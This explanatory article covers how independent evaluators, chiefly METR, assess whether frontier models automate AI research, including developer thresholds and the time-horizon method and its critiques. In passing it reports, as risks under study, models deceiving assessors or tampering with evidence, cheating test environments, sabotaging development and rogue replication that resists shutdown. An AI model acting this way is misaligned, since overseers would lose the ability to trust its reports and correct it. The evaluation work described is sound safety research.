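# How independent evaluators have judged the risk that frontier AI models automate AI research

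## What an outside evaluator has to decide

AI research automation means that AI systems do some or all of the work of AI research and development in place of people: designing experiments, coding and running them, and interpreting the results. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models already use them in their own laboratories. Several of these companies have also published safety policies that set thresholds, which are levels of capability or speed-up at which they will strengthen their safeguards or report more to the public. Each company judges for itself whether one of its models has reached a threshold. A few outside bodies have published findings on the same question, chiefly METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the testing institutes of the British and American governments.

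### Why developers treat automated research as a danger

Most of the dangers in these policies are things somebody might do with a model, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a network. Faster AI research does no direct harm of that kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that faster research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly, since better AI research produces models with more of every ability, including the worrying ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasizes oversight, warning that new capabilities and risks might appear faster than the company's current practices can find and contain them. One of those risks is that people lose control of the AI system itself.

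Much of this depends on calendar time. Testing a model, watching how it behaves in use and tightening the security around it can take weeks or months. OpenAI's example of a dangerous pace is a new generation of models in four weeks, a fifth of the time a comparable step took in 2024. Safety staff would then also have four weeks per generation, and could fall behind unless AI sped up their work as much as everybody else's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) forecasts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. Anthropic, however, warns that by the time research is automated, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be good at deception. An assessor would therefore have to consider whether the systems under assessment had tampered with the evidence.

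Automation could also give a small group a large lead. Of the ways this could happen, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers theft most fully. Anyone who obtained a model that can automate AI research, and had enough computing power to use it, might quickly reach capabilities much more powerful than those at Google's other danger levels, with no effective defence in place. The group could also be inside the company. Anthropic gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one reason for having a threshold for this capability, and recommends that a developer at this level restrict what its own employees, including the chief executive, can do with its models.

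### The thresholds

OpenAI calls this area AI self-improvement, Anthropic calls it automated R&D, and Google calls it machine-learning (ML) R&D. The table gives the date of each wording.

| Developer and date | Level | What has to be true | What the developer then plans or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against how those researchers worked in 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
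| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Critical | The model can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generational improvement (such as from the model o1 to o3) in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
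| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Automated R&D | Either the models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and this is plausibly due in large part to automated research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
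| Google, 17 April 2026 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Google has used the model to speed up AI development, with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3, and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before high-risk use |
| Google, 17 April 2026 | ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Security level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt, and a safety case before high-risk use |

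The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research institute, for how well a developer protects a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would have to copy. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet roughly level 4 when a model reaches Anthropic's own threshold, but does not promise to follow this recommendation if competitors do not.

Anthropic's doubling means two years' progress in one year. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research and the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Because the gains multiply, doubling that rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in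 a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The same measurement can meet one company's threshold and not another's. Suppose an evaluator established beyond doubt that AI had doubled the pace of progress at a laboratory. That would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is five times the 2024 pace. No outsider could say whether it met Google's, because Google attaches no number to "substantially". The companies also use different baselines, so even a figure such as "twice as fast" means little unless the evaluator states the baseline.

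Anthropic has also changed its definition, which matters for reading older findings. In March 2025 it split its threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically increase the rate at which AI systems scale up. The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In April, Anthropic reworded its language about a doubling of progress after readers said it could be clearer, and noted that the substance had not changed significantly. The July 2026 text contains no entry-level test, so a model able to replace every junior researcher, which would have met the lower 2025 level, might meet neither of the current conditions. Anthropic concedes in the same text that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible.

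OpenAI's wording may change too, since the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its framework. The announcement followed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach a different threshold, Critical in cybersecurity. That evidence, together with a security incident some weeks earlier, had led OpenAI to stop one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and to keep its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The self-improvement levels have not led to such a pause, but the episode suggests how much a threshold finding can affect a developer's plans.

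### Three separate questions

People arguing about these thresholds often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the model can do the work of AI researchers, whether AI research is in fact going faster because of it, and whether catastrophe is likely as a result.

A model can greatly speed up research without being able to replace a researcher. A researcher might spend one day in ten choosing what to test and judging the results, and the other nine writing code, repairing it and setting up runs. If a model does those nine days of work in minutes, the researcher gets through ten days' work in one. But if the model has poor judgement about what is worth testing, it cannot replace the researcher, so it fails Anthropic's substitution test and does not reach Google's automation level.

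This tenfold gain is in researcher uplift, not in progress. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. In a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out roughly how the two relate. On this account, AI capability is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers mostly improve the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, capability grows 81-fold in a year while computing power still grows only threefold, so algorithms must improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra's own estimate is close to this, at about 2.5 to 3 times the old rate.

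The next step is to convert faster progress in algorithms into an uplift in researchers' labour. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not supply more of it. Cotra assumed a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies together inputs each raised to some power, and gave labour and experimental computing equal weight. Output then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra put the necessary uplift at 4 to 9 times when the faster period begins. The uplift has to grow after that because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra arrived at perhaps 10 times, but warned that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

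The result depends heavily on the equal weights. If computing power for experiments counted twice as much as labour, the same tripling would take 27 times the labour instead of nine. Still, it is hard to dispute that progress grows by less than labour productivity, and Anthropic similarly warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Staff feeling twice as productive is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory has met the July 2026 threshold. A measured doubling of progress due to AI implies that staff have become several times faster.

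A model that could do every research task might still not speed up research if it cost thirty times as much as a person. Even a cheap model might not help if the laboratory had no computing power to spare for extra experiments. Anthropic and Google both address the first problem by including cost in their tests of full automation.

A capable model or a faster laboratory is not enough to establish a risk of catastrophe. That risk also depends heavily on whether acceleration feeds on itself. If each gain in capability speeds up researchers, they produce the next gain sooner, and Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra's essay also gives the main counterargument, which is that ideas get harder to find while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to sustain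 the new pace of progress. Which of these forces is stronger is an empirical question, and evaluators cannot answer it by checking whether a model has crossed a threshold at a single moment.

An evaluator also has to consider a developer's safeguards and how its models behave. METR proposes three investigations for judging the risk that people lose control of AI systems inside a company. One concerns acceleration. Another would examine the developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend). The third would establish whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. A laboratory might be moving at double speed and still pose little immediate danger if its staff could reliably catch a model that misbehaved. OpenAI and Google account for safeguards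 in their procedures. Once a model reaches a threshold, they judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

### The evaluators and their authority

METR has published more on AI research automation than any other outside body. It is funded by donations, including a 2024 grant through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme of the conference organisation TED. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure model usage. It has no legal powers. Its public list of evaluation reports has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026, none of them on a Google model. Twelve are partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR produced them without the developers' help.

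The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a federally funded part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was also founded as an AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Neither body is a regulator, and both test unreleased models with the developers' consent.

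The company always makes the decision about a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final word on a risk assessment. Anthropic commits to outside review only if a risk report covers a model that the company itself has judged to be over the automated R&D threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to form a view. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also ask for a review at any time.

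The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that companies with a large commercial interest in going on should not certify themselves. Its best evidence is OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the document of test results and safety conclusions released with the model. CAISI and the firm SecureBio had worked on biological risks, and CAISI, the UK institute and the firm Irregular had worked on cybersecurity, but no outside evaluator had worked on self-improvement. METR's list fits with this, as it has no report on GPT-5.5, although one on GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June 2026. The objection is strong on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain how an independent body would get the information it needs to make the ruling. For this threshold, most of that information is inside the companies.

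### Four kinds of outside work

Outsiders have gone about the task in four ways, and each suits some of the three questions better than others.

The most familiar approach is to test a model, often before its public release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The evaluator gives the model tasks from software engineering or AI research and scores the results, for instance as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The scores are evidence about capability and can bear directly on three of the conditions in the table: OpenAI's superhuman research agent, Anthropic's full substitution and Google's automation level. The other four conditions are facts about a company. An evaluator cannot learn from test tasks whether OpenAI's researchers work as though each had a mid-career engineer helping them, or whether progress at Anthropic has doubled.

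Some things can only be measured inside the company, by someone with access to its internal results and staff. Google says that in its own decisions it may use information about how much it is speeding up its research, in addition to tests. METR carried out an investigation of this kind at Anthropic in 2026. Cotra, who did not take part and has not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic's threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic had said only that it might imminently be crossed.

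Reviewing a developer's argument is closer to refereeing than to measurement. The reviewer receives a risk report, which explains how much catastrophic risk the developer believes its models pose, and judges whether the conclusion follows. Anthropic wants its reviewers to say whether the report contains enough information, how sound the reasoning is, where they disagree, how the company could reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are justified. It aims for reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. This is the only one of the four jobs that directly addresses how likely a catastrophe is. Its weakness is that the developer has chosen and produced most of the evidence.

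Finally, an evaluator can measure models that are already public without the developer's help or permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, and the developer can't redact the results. But the evaluator sees each model only after its release, and never sees the more advanced ones that a company keeps for its own research. A long series of such measurements can show that AI progress in general has sped up, but not whether this happened because research was automated or because companies bought more chips and hired more people, and Anthropic's definition depends on the cause.

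## Measuring the length of tasks a model can complete

METR's best-known measurement of public models is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A benchmark score such as 80% means little to a reader who hasn't seen the questions, and models approach the maximum score so quickly that it is hard to compare old and new models on the same test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed human working time as a common unit.

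None of the developers mention hours of work in their thresholds, so drawing a conclusion about AI research automation from a time horizon requires a further argument. The strength of that argument depends on how METR estimates the hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute to thirty hours. The suite's longer tasks include writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules (56 minutes), and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours). The last seven are RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark made up entirely of machine-learning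 research engineering. RE-Bench is the part of the suite closest to the work that the thresholds describe, but all seven tasks are eight hours long, so on their own they can't show how a model's performance changes as tasks get longer.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). The average excludes failed attempts, which made up nearly half of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. For 21 tasks without human timings, METR used its researchers' estimates.

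METR tests a model by connecting it to an agent harness, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first adjust the harness on a small practice set of tasks. They then start six independent runs (eight in the 2025 paper) at each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on time and tokens. Software and people check the runs for cheating, which means raising the score by exploiting the test environment or breaking the task's rules, and reviewers settle any corrections. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

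Every run ends up as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. An RE-Bench run, for example, has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent, meaning the model with its harness, completes the task, and t is the task's length in human time. Fitting the formula gives two numbers for each agent, the 50% time horizon h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), or 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the expression in the outer brackets equals 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), because σ(1.39)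 is 0.8. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes that expression as much as going from ten to twenty.

To calculate a 95% confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of its data and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each resample randomly selects families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for error in the human timings.

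A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent chance in the curve therefore comes from differences between tasks that take people the same time.

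### A worked example

METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) with 50% success and tasks of 27 minutes with 80% success. These two points determine the whole curve. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings, and the expression inside σ changes by 1.39 between them. The slope is therefore 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling of task length.

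An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, or 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes. Multiplying 0.73 by 0.41 gives 0.30, and σ(−0.30) is 0.43, so the curve predicts that Opus 4.5 completes 43% of eight-hour tasks. By the same method, it predicts 71% for one-hour tasks and 22% for forty-hour tasks, although forty hours is longer than any task in the suite.

Opus 4.5's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, yet its 80% horizon was slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. For automating AI research, the 50% horizon is more relevant to a laboratory that checks everything its agents produce, because it can get a lot out of a model that succeeds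 half the time. A laboratory that wants to leave its agents unsupervised needs the greater reliability that the 80% horizon measures.

A flat curve also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. With a slope of 0.41, each doubling of task length near the 50% point lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points, so a model that did ten points better at every length would have roughly twice the horizon. The suite at that time had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and one more success among them would have raised the success rate on those tasks by seven points.

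The published 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower, a gap of three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the pace reported in the 2025 paper. METR said the suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. Judging from its experience with the model rather than from the calculation, it added that it would be surprised if the true figure were above 20 hours.

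### The series up to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affected the trend.

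The interval on the trend is much narrower than the interval on a single model's horizon because all the models take the same tests. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next will hardly change. The paper therefore puts more weight on the slope than on any model's horizon. It also found early signs of faster growth. The horizon of o3 was clearly above the long-run trend, and when the shortest tasks were left out, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period.

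The suite soon became too easy. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that the tasks that determined its first estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to its announcement (METR, 2026). METR also changed its testing software, but found that this accounted for only a small share of the changes in the estimates.

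The revision made progress look faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, reasoning that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and could not sustain that growth once it made up a large part of their computing budgets.

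The extra tasks narrowed the intervals only briefly. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advised against taking the 12 hours literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. Cotra still thought the result was meaningful. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year had been 24 hours, which already seemed much too conservative by early March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

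| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | Original |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
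| Best public models | As of November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next large revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* had calculated in the winter. The slowdown expected in that post had not yet appeared.

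Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the best models as able to finish a task of about a working week, but the 27-hour figure is only a little over three eight-hour days. It also comes from different tasks than the earlier figures in the table, so comparing it with the 4 hours 49 minutes of a year before mixes progress with a change of test. That comparison gives a doubling time of about five months, not 3.6 months.

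The human timing data have also become weaker. Faisal notes that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is understandable, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than all the timing that went into the 2025 paper. But the whole measure is based on human time, which METR is now largely estimating for the longest tasks.

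The update also compared models directly with skilled humans whom METR tested, and the models usually matched or beat them on the coding and optimization tasks. This comparison avoids part of the problem with estimated times because it relies on what people and models achieved rather than estimates of how long a task should take. It is also closer to Anthropic's and Google's conditions about replacing staff, although writing and optimizing code is only part of what those staff do.

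METR added tasks whose results no program can score. Models did worse on these, though they are improving. One task was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated every model "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be true if nobody at METR would choose to run a borderline design. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

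Evaluation design deserves more attention than the philosophy task because it is AI research that METR's staff do as their job. It requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how the measurement could go wrong. Improving from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year is fast. But there are few tasks of this kind, and METR has no doubling time for them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

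### How much depends on METR's choices

Outside analysts have reworked METR's data under different assumptions, and their results generally support METR's view that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the assumption that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a human. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. If all the timings were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every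 variation.

METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler had no data to test. Those people would finish sooner, so the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are and the newest models' horizons would come out too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR reports.

There is less support for the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose roughly evenly outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend the length of tasks it can complete from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours,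 although both are tenfold increases.

This matters for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, which at 27 minutes lies inside the flat stretch, but it has little effect on the newest models' 50% horizons, which are far above half an hour. If difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small change in reliability could change Opus 4.5's 80% horizon a lot, and the slope of 0.41 is uncertain for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so that readers can see such problems.

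A shortage of tasks at one length can also distort a model's score. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. Its 50% horizon should have been more than an hour, but METR's figure was 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the fitted curve. There were only six such tasks, most of them hacking contests, and the post suggests that developers may have been wary of training models to hack. A developer that did train its models on hacking contests could have gained a much longer horizon without making them better at anything else.

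### From software tasks to AI research

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and its reasons apply equally to AI researchers.

One limitation is that the work is marked by a program. Software can pass every automated test and still be badly organised, or solve the problem in a way that the people who maintain the project don't want. METR's *Notes*, a page of its shorter findings, reports a check of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software. Maintainers of such software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR also found that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

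In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how such differences affect the trend. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, resources are limited or the surroundings change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is METR's best reply to the objection, though even the messier tasks in its suite had clear goals and automatic scoring.

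Another reason is that the people who set the timings had never seen the code before. When METR gave a few internal software problems to both contractors and the staff who maintained that code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon might therefore amount to only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. METR accepts this point and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

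At a frontier laboratory, a model would have to replace experienced staff. Applying the same ratios to 27 hours gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours, but the ratios come from a small set of problems, and being new to the code probably slows people proportionally less on long projects. A contractor who takes a day to learn the code spends half of a two-day job that way, but only a small part of a two-month one.

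Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), pointed out that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks that could settle this. The question may soon be pressing, because a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours (one month of work) in about September 2027. The 2025 paper's extrapolation put that point between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

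The hardest objection to answer is that time horizons may not reflect a model's judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. METR also needs checkable answers to score its tasks automatically, so the time horizon mostly samples the kind of work on which training has been most effective. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. Choosing a research direction is hard to check because the researcher may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

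METR's earlier study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but at different absolute levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting the automation of AI research therefore requires knowing whether the gap between models' time horizons on software and on tasks that need research judgement is constant or growing.

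In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that, at 80% success, models could complete real work tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, or between six and nine hours.

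One weakness of the comparison is that Naam inferred the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one scale, rather than using horizons measured by METR. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. Kwa says that if 2% of the tasks in METR's own suite were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Similarly, if a fifth of the tasks OpenAI's staff give their agents are impossible or too vague, even a perfect model could barely reach 80%, whatever the length of the tasks. Naam's critics also raised the problem of impossible tasks.

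If the gap is real, whether it is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which at the current pace would delay every extrapolated date by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and it conflicts with the parallel trends that Kwa and colleagues found on messier tasks. But unlike their comparison, it comes from actual research work.

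A smaller test is consistent with Naam's figures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result again describes the models' present level. Measuring how fast models are approaching that standard would require repeated tests of the same kind.

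Some critics think METR's number is too low. People also fail at long tasks, so a model that completes half of them may already be as good as the people who set the timings. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, proposes measuring models against the success rates of METR's human testers, and finds that horizons measured this way have risen much more steeply. If a model's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer, the model can match them at every length. Its horizon relative to people then has no upper limit, even if its 50% horizon is only hours long. The direct comparisons in the November update give this view some support for coding and optimization, but not for designing evaluations.

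A short horizon has always been more useful than a long one for judging whether a model has reached a developer's threshold. A model that fails most tasks a few hours long, even tidy and self-contained ones, cannot do a researcher's whole job, and METR could reason this way when it assessed GPT-5 in 2025. A horizon of 27 hours is too long for the same reasoning to rule out much. It also does not show that a model can replace researchers, because the test suite contains so little work that depends on judgement.

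## Turning a measurement into a verdict on risk

METR's August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of an outside evaluator using a time horizon to judge how dangerous a model is. For about a year before that, METR had published measurements of new models but had mostly declined to say how dangerous the models were.

### Early evaluations

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists seven evaluations that METR published in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between August 2024 and April 2025. In the first, METR ran GPT-4o in a simple agent harness on 77 tasks from 30 families. A month later, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had already tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

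That caveat explains why METR drew so few conclusions. A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the cause may be a clumsy harness, a faulty task or a poor prompt. To call a model safe, an evaluator needs to know the most it could do for someone who had spent months learning to get the best out of it, and METR had only weeks to do that.

In February 2025, METR said GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks. But METR based this mainly on its general understanding of what such models can and can't do, and described its own tests only as consistent with it. OpenAI had also shared some internal results, and METR thought checking a developer's results could be a promising form of outside oversight.

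METR was no more confident about o3 in April. In an article on the short time available for these tests, TechCrunch quoted METR as saying it had used only simple harnesses and expected more effort to produce higher scores. METR also said testing models before release was not enough to manage the risk.

OpenAI rated its models throughout this period, as its rules then required. It could release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated High or below. One category, "model autonomy", combined self-improvement with a model's ability to copy itself out of the company and acquire resources. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in this category. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium, because it was better at coding and research engineering. It still did poorly on tests of the real machine-learning research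 ability required for a High rating.

### The argument about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks on GPT-5's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, and published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* on 7 August 2025. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI summarises four conclusions, all of them tentative:

- GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster.
- It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or to sabotage AI development.
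- It was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication, which means acquiring the resources to run independently of people and keeping them when people try to shut it down.
- All of this was true with some margin, and would probably stay true through some further development.

METR based its conclusions about sabotage and rogue replication on much the same evidence as its conclusion about research automation. GPT-5's abilities were in line with the existing trend and seemed far below what these risks would require, its written reasoning contained little sign of deception, and OpenAI had reported no new cause for concern. Of the three arguments, the one about research automation depends most directly on the time horizon.

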